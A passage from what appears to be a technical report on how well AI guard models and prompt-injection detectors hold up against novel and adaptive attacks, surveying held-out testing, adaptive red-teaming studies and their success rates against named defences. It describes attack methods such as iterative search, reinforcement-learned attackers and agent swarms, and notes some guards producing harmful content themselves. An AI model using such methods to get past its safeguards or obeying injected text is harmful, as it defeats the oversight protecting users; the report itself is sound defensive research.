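Fomin's figures do not prove that dataset cues cause the whole gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe only lowered its average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features took over. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts explain the drop.

The two columns of the accuracy table use different samples, so some of the differences between them could come from the choice of prompts. For example, the official Mosscap test set has 27,728 prompts, while the left-out version has 10,114. This weakness does not affect the drop from 0.996 to 0.912, because both figures come from the same pool.

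Datasets may also define "malicious" differently, which is a more serious difficulty. Some include any request for harmful information, while others include only attempts to override instructions or extract a secret. One commercial injection detector in Fomin's comparison caught all the extraction attempts and none of the harmful requests, which is reasonable for a tool built to find injections. Even a detector that has learned one definition perfectly will lose points on a dataset that uses another, and this widens the gap as if the detector had failed to generalise.

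The pooled AUC also mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so a probe may rank a new dataset's prompts fairly well and still perform badly at a fixed threshold. Good ranking alone helps little in practice, because developers have to set the threshold before the new attacks arrive.

Single-class datasets do not fully explain the gap in accuracy, which was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts.

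Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a similar pattern in detectors of rule violations. In their main dataset, 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training cases, but excluding those cases hardly changed the AUC (0.962 and 0.956). Leaving out entire datasets had a much larger effect. The average AUC was 0.849 when they calibrated their detector on the dataset being tested and 0.728 when they calibrated it on the others. Their detector needs only about ten labelled pairs per dataset, so it can memorise little. A guard model fine-tuned on thousands of cases might benefit more from shared rules.

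The leave-one-dataset-out test can also be too lenient. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in other datasets. Leaving out one dataset does not remove its copies from the rest, so some of the good results on benign text may still come from memorization. Datasets can share shortcuts too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found this to be common in question answering, where a model could rely on the same shortcut in the new dataset as in the old. Because the left-out prompts are fixed in advance, the test does not include an attacker who adapts to the detector.

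For these reasons, the result is useful as a range of plausible values for $m_{\text{new}}$, the miss rate on attacks from outside the corpus, but it is not an estimate of the miss rate in use. The Llama probe's miss rate ranged from 1.1% to 57.2% across the six attack-only datasets when each was left out of training. A held-out score alone gives developers no basis for choosing a value within that range, or for suspecting that the range is so wide.

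### How to split by group

Developers can keep copies and shared templates from inflating held-out scores by shuffling groups of cases instead of single cases. Cases with the same template or scenario form a group, and the whole group goes to one side of the split. Developers record the template, scenario and source of each case when they build the corpus, since these are hard to reconstruct later.

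The paired safe and unsafe versions of a scenario belong on the same side of the split too. If one is in the training data and the other is held out, a guard model that has memorised the scenario will give the held-out version the wrong label, which can make the held-out score too low.

Records will not reveal every copy, so a text search has to find the rest. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, an evaluation of their company's own detector, break each prompt into overlapping pieces of five characters. They compare two prompts by their Jaccard similarity:

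$$J = \frac{\text{number of pieces that both prompts contain}}{\text{number of different pieces in the two prompts together}}$$

Prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more join the same group. A corpus of 20,000 trajectories has about 200 million pairs, so the two authors use MinHash, which finds likely matches from short fingerprints of each text. Overlapping groups then merge, so if A is a near-copy of B, and B comes from the same parent prompt as C, all three stay together. They also stratify this split, because otherwise a change in the mix of attacks and benign prompts could look like an effect of leakage.

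Goehausen and Sousa take their main scores from an ordinary random split and use the grouped split as a check. Reversing the two would be more cautious for a safety claim. They acknowledge that the search misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded versions, and plan to add comparisons by meaning. If every agent trajectory begins with the same long tool descriptions, the search may instead put the entire corpus in one group, so developers should remove such shared text first.

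Splitting by group cannot expose a cue that appears in every group. In the network traffic study, recall was above 99% under both splits when the features included timestamps, because the recording date alone identified the attacks. Removing such a cue requires changing the corpus. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* puts a harmful and a harmless request into the same shells, so the shell's wording doesn't predict the label. Adding harmless encoded prompts would do the same for Akhi's classifier.

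Grouping leaves fewer independent units to test on. With 50 templates, a held-out tenth contains only five, far too few for a reliable miss rate. The developers can instead run ten rounds, withhold five different templates in each, and combine the results so that every template is tested once. They must then train the guard model ten times. Each round took minutes for Fomin's probes, but fine-tuning a large guard model that many times could be too expensive. In that case the developers might withhold only the sources that differ most from the rest. They can also group by tool, attack author or domain to test larger changes.

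Running the random split as well is useful because the difference between the two scores shows how much the near-copies contributed. If the invented pipeline still misses about 1% of unsafe cases when whole templates are absent from training, its developers have little to worry about from near-copies. If it misses 5%, most of its apparent success on the hardest cases came from recalling text it had already seen.

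## What makes an attack novel, and how far detection falls

Splitting a corpus by template still leaves the same sources in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't test the assumption that future attacks will come from the process that made the corpus. The drop in the leave-one-dataset-out results already casts doubt on that assumption. But datasets differ in many ways at once, so those results don't show which differences cause the drop.

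### Degrees of novelty

An attack is novel only relative to what a guard model has trained on. It can be new in at least five ways, listed here roughly from mild to severe:

| What is new | Example | Split that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A known injection, rephrased | Random split |
| Tool or domain | A known trick in a calendar entry, when the corpus has it only in emails | Hold out every case that uses certain tools |
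| Author | A known trick, written by a person or model whose attacks are not in the corpus | Hold out every attack by one author |
| Attack family | A trick that works differently, such as a tool that turns malicious after approval | Hold out the whole family |
| Kind of harm | A financial loss, when the corpus has only data leaks | Hold out every case with that harm |

A random split tests only new wording, because every tool, author, family and harm with many cases appears in both the training and test sets. If a family has 50 cases in the invented pipeline's corpus, the chance that a random tenth held out for testing includes all 50, leaving none for training, is about 1 in 10<sup>50</sup>.

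This order is rough. A real attack may be new in several of these ways at once, but most tests change one thing at a time.

### New tools from a familiar source

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, goes further than a random split. It presents guard models for whole trajectories. The models are trained on synthetic data, as are those in the later *AgentDoG 1.5*. Each synthetic trajectory combines one of 8 risk sources (such as a prompt injection), one of 14 failure modes (such as acting without confirmation) and one of 10 kinds of harm. Quality checks remove about half of the generated trajectories.

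The test set, ATBench, has 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe. The team built it with a separate library of 2,292 tools, none of which appear in the training data, but used the same generation method and the same lists of risks, failures and harms as for the training data. "Unseen" therefore means new tools and the situations they bring with them, not a new author, attack family or kind of harm.

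The team also tested the guards on two outside benchmarks of agent trajectories, R-Judge and ASSE-Safety. These are the miss rates:

| Model | ATBench | R-Judge | ASSE-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen3-4B | 4.4% | 2.0% | 22.7% |
| AgentDoG, built on Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4% | 2.7% | 22.6% |
| AgentDoG, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B before guard training | 47.2% | 37.6% | 66.9% |
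| GPT-5.2, a general model | 2.4% | 3.0% | 25.6% |

It is tempting to blame novelty for the rise from 4.4% to 22.7%. But GPT-5.2 shows the same rise, and nobody trained it on AgentDoG's corpus. ASSE-Safety is probably just harder, or draws the line between safe and unsafe in a different place. (GPT-5.2 is not a perfect yardstick, since it was one of four models whose votes helped set the ATBench labels.)

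Comparing the same model before and after guard training shows transfer more clearly than miss rates do. Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 31.2 points on ATBench, and by 23.4 on R-Judge and 19.5 on ASSE-Safety, which come from other teams. So between 60% and 75% of the gain carried over to other teams' data, much more than one would infer from the miss rates.

The accuracy of the same Qwen3-4B guard fell from 92.8% to 64.0% on a later version of ATBench. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) kept the lists of risks, failures and harms but doubled the number of trajectories and made them more than twice as long on average. It also added delayed triggers, where something planted early in a run takes effect several turns later. Most of the drop in accuracy came from false alarms, whose rate rose from about 10% to about 61%, while the miss rate rose from 4.4% to 11.1%.

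A developer who held out each category in AgentDoG's lists would not have tested length or delay, which are neither attack families nor kinds of harm.

### New services, authors and attack types

*AgentRedBench* tested one guard against several kinds of novelty separately. The guard is a small text classifier that scans what tools return to an agent. It was trained on attacks from two Claude models, covering 20 of the benchmark's 24 services (products such as Gmail and Jira).

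| What was new to the guard | Attacks tested | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four services, including Slack and Salesforce | 133 | 0.8% |
| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 10.0% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 14.5% |
| Attacks that start in one service and do harm in another | 220 | 11.8% |
| One of the three attack types | not stated | 11.4% to 18.3% |

New services made almost no difference, but new authors raised the miss rate more than tenfold. The exact ratio is uncertain because the 0.8% miss rate comes from a single miss. An attacker would get through once in seven to ten tries instead of once in 130. The change can look smaller when stated as recall, which fell from 99% to 85% or 90%, and *AgentRedBench* calls it a "modest recall drop".

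A likely reason is that the guard relies on surface features. *AgentRedBench* chose a small classifier because these attacks have recurring markers, such as certain footers and styles of web address. Another model writes the same type of attack differently, so some of the markers disappear.

The test on attack types comes closest to simulating a new kind of harm, because the types differ in what the attacker changes: a link in the agent's reply, the recipient of a message, or the content of a record. For each type, the team trained a guard on the other two and tested it on the one left out. But all three types exploit vague instructions from the user and come from the same set of scenarios, so a less closely related type of attack could be much harder to catch.

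Guards that were not trained on tool results do far worse. Four public guards, trained mostly on chat text, each caught less than 10% of the 133 attacks. A new kind of input can therefore make a guard miss nearly every attack, even though a guard trained on twenty services handles a new service easily. StackOne built both the benchmark and the winning guard, so the comparison favours its own product, but its finding that misses rise with new authors goes against its interest.

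The developers of the invented pipeline could run the same test with little extra work if they recorded which model wrote each synthetic trajectory. Suppose they hold out one model's attacks and the miss rate on those attacks rises from 1% to 12%. If half of the attacks in deployment come from authors outside the corpus, the overall miss rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 12% = 6.5%.

### Public prompts and newly written ones

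*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts that the guards cannot have trained on. All nine guards with published figures were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 points.

Part of that fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through therefore loses accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at recognising harm. The last column corrects for this by estimating the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught:

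| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop in points | Harmful prompts caught, public and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 51%, 46% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 59%, 47% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22%, 19% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 34%, 24% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83%, 43% |
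| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 49%, 22% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 49%, 19% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 85%, 37% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91%, 29% |

(The estimates assume that each guard passed all ten harmless prompts in the new set. If it blocked some of them, its figure for new harmful prompts could be up to 7 points higher.)

After the correction, the drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B nearly disappears, since it was catching about a fifth of harmful prompts all along. The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on public prompts, is as large as before.

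Young suspects that some guards trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind. Most public ones ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones give a plausible business or research reason. On average, the guards let through 87% of the 28 prompts that used corporate language. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they may be harder than the public ones even for a guard trained on neither. Some labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples of a new attack is a question about what protects against social engineering, which a security trainer might well ask.

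These figures are a year old, and the companies may have replaced several of the models since, so the figures are better evidence of how misleading a public score can be than of how well current guards work.

Two of the guards, Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, also sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it and so produced the harmful content themselves, a failure that a miss rate does not measure. Young found such replies in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively.

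### Tests that developers call "out-of-domain"

Many papers now report an out-of-domain score next to the in-domain one, but the label doesn't show how different the domain is. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard to check an agent's tool calls against a company's written rules, such as a limit on transfers. Violating calls got past the guard in 8.2% of in-domain attack episodes and 7.9% of out-of-domain ones. Both tests use the same simulator, ten families of rules and construction method, and only the groups of scenarios are new, so the similar rates are weak evidence that the guard can handle novel attacks.

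Shang and colleagues also tested the guard on VIOLA, an outside collection of runs by teams of agents, where the attack success rate was 18.75% and the guard blocked something in 12 of the 18 harmless runs. Runs average about 15 calls, and a single false alarm counts against the whole run. Compared with the same model before training, the guard let through 58% fewer attacks in-domain, 54% fewer out-of-domain and 31% fewer on VIOLA. The 31% figure is rough because VIOLA has only 96 attack runs. Shang and colleagues say their two main tests do not establish that the guard generalizes to new types of policy or new deployments.

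Results on an outside benchmark can also look better than they are. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) present VERA, a system that attacks agents in sandboxes and checks whether the harm happened. They trained an existing guard, Qwen3Guard, on VERA's data. The guard's accuracy on VERA's own cases rose from 67.0% to 93.0%. On R-Judge, an outside benchmark, its recall rose from 32.3% to 77.9%, but its accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 61.7%.

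Recall rose that much with so little gain in accuracy because false alarms rose as well. The published scores imply that the false alarm rate on R-Judge went from about 10% to about 56%. The guard flagged 46 more of every hundred safe cases, the same increase as for unsafe cases. On that benchmark it had mostly learned to flag more cases, although Feng and colleagues treat the result as preliminary evidence of generalisation.

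AgentDoG erred in the other direction, flagging roughly nine in ten of VERA's safe cases. Its accuracy on VERA's cases was 49.0%. Different definitions probably explain some of this. VERA counts a violation only if the harm took place, while AgentDoG's labels treat a trajectory as unsafe if any step was unsafe. An agent that attempts something dangerous and fails could therefore be safe under VERA's definition but unsafe under AgentDoG's.

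### Guards that transfer well

Some guards perform nearly as well on new data. All three AgentDoG models miss less than 3% of the unsafe cases in R-Judge, which other researchers made from records of real agents. Li and colleagues trained a small general model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 synthetic trajectories, and its accuracy on R-Judge rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. R-Judge has been public since 2024, so the underlying models may have seen some of it before their guard training. That could explain a high starting score, but it is less likely to explain the gain.

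The largest improvement comes from robotics. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, studied attackers who only rearrange the objects in a room, so that an ordinary task does damage. For example, a robot told to clear a desk might pull away a book that is holding up something heavy. Liu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to predict the consequences of each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. These are the shares of trapped scenes in which the hazard occurred:

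| Test | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of five robot controllers | 83.4% | 7.2% |
| Simulation, scene templates held out of training | not stated | 8.0% |
| Physical robots, 420 trials in each condition | 82.4% | 19.5% |

New templates raised the hazard rate by less than a percentage point. Moving from simulation to physical robots raised it by 12 points, though the guard still prevented about three-quarters of the hazards. The guard did worst when an obstacle stood in the robot's path, with between 35% and 50% of those trials ending in a collision. All of these tests use the same seven kinds of trap as the training data, so they show that the guard transfers well to new scenes and real hardware, but they don't measure how well it handles other kinds of trap.

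Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a different kind of counterexample in *AutoRAS*. Their system designs whole teams of agents, including their safeguards, rather than training a guard. It scores each design on correct answers, cost and resistance to attacks and internal faults. They report that its designs lost less performance under attack than those of 11 other methods and transferred well. But the resistance score depends on the violations that a monitoring model detects during the design process, so a design gets no credit for resisting an attack that the monitor can't recognise.

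EnvTrap's guard may succeed partly because it has to judge what the action will do. The attacker in those tests writes no text, so the guard has no attacker's style to memorise.

### When the ranking holds but the level falls

Despite these drops, the held-out score may still show which guard will do best against new attacks. Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data often rises together, as it did for image classifiers retested on a rebuilt ImageNet. If the same is true of guards, developers can choose the one with the best held-out score and, on an optimistic view, need not worry much about the exact level.

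The two versions of ATBench partly support this. Twelve models have published accuracies on both, and the rank correlation is 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But average accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

But the agreement comes mostly from weak models ranking low on both versions. Among the five models that led on the older version, the correlation is slightly negative. AgentDoG fell from first place to third, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from fifth to first. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, but their order matters to developers, who will choose a guard from among the leaders. AgentDoG also had an advantage because it was the only one of the five trained on data from the same process as the test.

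In Young's comparison, the nine guards' accuracy ranking on public prompts barely predicts their ranking on new ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. The correlation rises to about 0.6 when the guards are ranked by the estimated share of harmful prompts they catch, so the different mix of prompts in the two sets explains some of the change in ranking. LlamaGuard-3-1B comes fourth on public harmful prompts and first on new ones.

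A held-out score is therefore reasonable for discarding poor guards but less reliable for choosing between good ones, particularly if one of them was trained on data from the same source as the test. Even a perfect ranking would not give the developers of the invented pipeline the miss rate they need.

### Why no list of attack families is complete

Holding out each attack family in turn is worth doing because it shows how the pipeline copes with families that are new to it. But developers need examples of a family before they can hold it out, so the test covers only families that somebody has already thought of.

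Suppose the developers hold out 20 families one at a time, and the pipeline handles all of them well. If the 20 were a random sample of all the families that attackers will ever use, the reasoning behind the rule of three would apply to families in place of cases. The share $q$ of families that defeat the pipeline could still be as high as

$$(1-q)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 14\%$$

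With only three families, as in *AgentRedBench*, the limit is 63%. Even these limits are too optimistic, because the known families are the ones researchers found first or found easiest to write down, not a random sample. An attacker who studies the defence also has a reason to look for a family that isn't yet known.

Updating the list helps, but the list will always lag behind. The VERA paper argues that agents and their tools change faster than any manually curated list of risks can track, so its system builds its lists automatically from research papers. It extracted 124 kinds of risk, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment from about 800 papers. A new entry needs support from at least five papers or attack scenarios, which keeps out noise but also excludes any attack that nobody has yet described.

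Combining known elements in new ways extends a test's coverage a little. AgentDoG lists 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, which allow 1,120 combinations. A test could hold some of these combinations out of training, though each element would still appear there in other combinations.

Checks on the outcome of an action are less exposed to this problem. If a rule forbids transfers above $500, a check on the amount stops a larger transfer even if the agent was persuaded by a trick that nobody has seen before. Shang and colleagues recommend using such checks where they are available. But someone has to write each rule in advance, and the check needs the relevant facts before the action happens. These checks also miss harms that no rule covers, such as a series of permitted transfers that together empty an account.

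## Attackers who adapt to the defence

The attacks on an agent can drift away from the corpus without anyone intending it. When a company connects the agent to a new service, or its customers start writing in another language, familiar attacks appear in new contexts. This drift can raise or lower the miss rate, but an attacker deliberately steers attacks towards the pipeline's weak spots. Someone who wants an agent to leak a file will drop the attacks that the pipeline blocks and keep working on the ones that nearly succeed.

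An attack is adaptive if the attacker revises it in response to the defence it faces. A static attack is a fixed text written before the test. A held-out split contains only static attacks, and so does a dataset or attack family that developers leave out of training.

The earlier estimate of a 4.9% miss rate in use is also too low when attackers adapt, because it assumes that only 10% of attacks are new and that the pipeline misses 40% of those. An attacker who notices that new attacks work better will send only new ones, which raises the miss rate to 40%. If the attacker then works out which new attacks get through and sends only those, the miss rate rises towards 100%.

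### The average case and the worst case

A held-out score estimates an average, but a determined attacker is looking for the maximum. Let $\text{miss}(x)$ be the probability that the pipeline lets attack $x$ through. Then

$$m_{\text{average}} = \sum_x P(x)\,\text{miss}(x), \qquad m_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A}\ \text{miss}(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of attack $x$ in the distribution the test data is drawn from, and $A$ is the set of attacks the attacker can find. $P$ does not appear in the second expression because an attacker who has found an attack can use it no matter how rare it is in the corpus.

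A guard model might catch every phrasing of a harmful request except one in a million. A test on 1,000 random phrasings has a 0.1% chance of including the one it misses, so the guard will almost certainly get a perfect score. But if somebody finds that phrasing and posts it on a forum, everyone who reads the post can get through every time, even though the guard's miss rate on random phrasings is still one in a million.

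The example works only if someone can find the phrasing. A password check would also fail if judged by its worst case over every possible input, because exactly one string gets through. It is safe to use because nobody can search all the possible strings. Safety therefore depends on the set $A$, which is determined by how many tries the attacker has, what they know about the defence, and how good they are at searching.

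### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With the invented pipeline's miss rate of 1%, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting at least one attack through in ten tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. By the rule of three in reverse, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ tries, where $p$ is the miss rate. If the developers cut the miss rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 tries for the same chance. A program can easily make that many, though it would be a lot for a person to type.

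Real tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk of a successful attack. It overestimates the risk when some targets are harder than others. If an attack always works on 1% of tasks and never on the other 99%, an attacker limited to one random task has a 1% chance of success no matter how often they try. The formula underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because their later tries are more likely to succeed than the first.

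Both effects show up in published tests. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute), repeated the same attacks 25 times on five tasks. In July 2026, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios against its model Claude Opus 5. The attacker had prepared on the same scenarios with earlier models. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let an attacker model read the target's earlier replies before each new try.

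| Test | Success per try | Tries | Formula predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, same attack repeated | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Anthropic, attacker prepared on earlier models | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Jain and colleagues, attacker learns between tries | 0.3% (first try) | 15 | 4.7% | 11.4% |

The formula predicts too much success in the first two tests, as expected when some targets are much harder than others, and too little only in the third. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, since the 0.3% comes from three successes, but Jain and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on three of their scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who had the same 15 tries but no such record won none of 36.

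### What an attacker learns in fifteen rounds

The benchmark behind those figures has 21 scenarios. In each, the attacker controls one piece of the target's input, such as a supplier's email, and tries to make the target break a rule of its task, for instance by approving a paper that should fail. The target has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds.

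| Target | Attacks successful after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

(Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.)

If testing had stopped after one round, all three models would have looked nearly perfect. By a rough estimate from the published counts, attackers won 0.3% of first rounds, about 1.7% of second and third rounds, and between 0.5% and 0.9% of later ones. The rise after the first round is consistent with attackers learning from a refusal. The rate probably fell later because they had already won the easy battles, although their cumulative success was still growing when the rounds ran out.

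These averages combine scenarios with very different results. Opus was the most robust model overall, but in a scenario where it had to protect a password from an earlier user's session, it gave the password away in 30 of 60 battles in a repeat experiment. GPT-5.4 did so in 6 and Gemini in 3. The order reversed when an attacker forged new reviewer scores for a paper, with Gemini accepting the paper in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in 0. An attacker who can choose the task will choose one where the target is weak, so neither 7.9% nor 16.8% measures how often that attacker would succeed.

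Success also depended on the attacker. Opus won 17% of its battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won 5%. For each target, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though in three times as many battles. The targets had no tools and only wrote structured answers, so the figures show how often attacks succeed against the models alone. An agent with a safety pipeline around it could resist more of them.

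### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of static and adaptive attacks. It covers 12 defences, and the originally reported attack success rates for most of them were near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other companies, presented the work at USENIX Security 2026.

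"The Attacker Moves Second" used four kinds of search to attack defences, choosing whichever seemed likely to work on a given defence. The first uses a model's internal gradients to choose changes to the text. The second trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for getting closer to its goal. In the third, a language model keeps revising the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

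Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt so that the agent pays more attention to the user's request. Static attacks on them succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% is a favourable case in which Spotlighting was combined with MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, static attacks got past the two prompting defences 28% and 21% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%.

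The full results for two models show how little the static score reveals. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, and the search had up to 800 tries at each:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
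| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so that test could not be used to compare the defences or tell whether any of them had an effect. The adaptive success rates ranged from 47% to 81%. Most successes took far fewer than 800 tries. The median was between 13 and 46 for Gemini and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

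Adaptive attacks got past three of the four detectors at least 90% of the time with Gemini. They got past PIGuard less often, 71% of the time, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74% without it. This drop helps to explain why PIGuard did so badly on AgentDojo in Liu's test, which allowed very few false alarms.

Human competitors, counted together, did better than the automated search, succeeding in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, compared with 69% for the search. However, hundreds of people could attack each scenario, while the search had a single run at it. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

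The competition also shows that a defence with a low average attack success rate can still fail in the worst case. Attackers beat the scenario that used GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, although only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, depending on how long the model could reason. That would be a lower miss rate than the invented pipeline's 1%, but the winner still had a working attack to reuse or share.

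Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they did not test all 12 on the same benchmarks. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a near-zero success rate for static attacks gave almost no information about how a defence would do against someone trying to break it.

### New attacks on an improved model

Developers can run into the same problem when they upgrade a model. In the January 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested an agent running on a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then red-teamed the new version to develop attacks specifically for it. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

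The red team wrote its attacks using a random subset of tasks and measured the 81% on held-out tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces that the red team had not designed them for, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target's exact environment to practise on.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and static attacks hardly ever work on the leading ones. Even the attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked in November 2026 whether this means that prompt injection is solved. Their attacker is a team of 16 AI agents that share results, and its aim is to make the target call one particular tool that has nothing to do with the user's request. These are the shares of 100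 scenarios in which it succeeded:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appears invulnerable only in the first column. In the next two, a stronger attacker and a larger budget raise the success rate against the same model to 13% and then 34%. A robustness figure therefore applies to a specific pair of target and attacker, and it can go out of date when a better attacker appears, even if the target hasn't changed.

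Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. In another experiment, the Argon attacker began with no stored strategies. Within 150 tries, it succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one from nothing, and in 95% when it could save what had worked in earlier scenarios.

Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the target models by using mostly harmless tool calls, which a model could not resist just by recognising something dangerous, and by switching off the external defences that normally accompany Gemini. In a small AgentDojo test with those defences on, another version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. That is a fairly good result for the defences, given that the target was the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, though 25 tries is a small number.

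### How strong an attacker to assume

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that disagreements about whether a defence works are often about the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker can do and know, such as whether they have hundreds of tries or full knowledge of the pipeline's design. In the threat model it calls standard, the attacker controls some of the material the agent reads, knows the defence and adapts to it, but cannot alter the model or the layer that enforces the rules.

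Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually don't know how a particular company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives similar reasons for allowing each kind of attack the same fixed number of queries: queries cost money, and a run of suspicious ones can expose the attacker.

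Some experiments support this position. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers made no progress without feedback, so a company that conceals why it blocked a request deprives them of useful information. In a separate experiment, letting the target remember earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. Knowing that an unlimited attacker can break two imperfect defences also does little to help a developer choose between them. A defence that raises the typical number of tries needed to break it from 13 to 110 may be worth having, and Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

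They justify assuming a strong attacker with a principle from computer security, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as cryptography does. But a few days of computing time is too little, because many attackers have access to that much.

Secrecy is a weak protection for agents in particular. Anthropic has published the design of auto mode, and anyone can download PIGuard and practise against it at home, where no one is counting the failed tries. Attackers may not even need the details. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. The competitors who broke every challenge did not know which defences they were facing, or whether there were any. (They could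 watch the agent's reasoning as it worked, which an outsider usually can't.)

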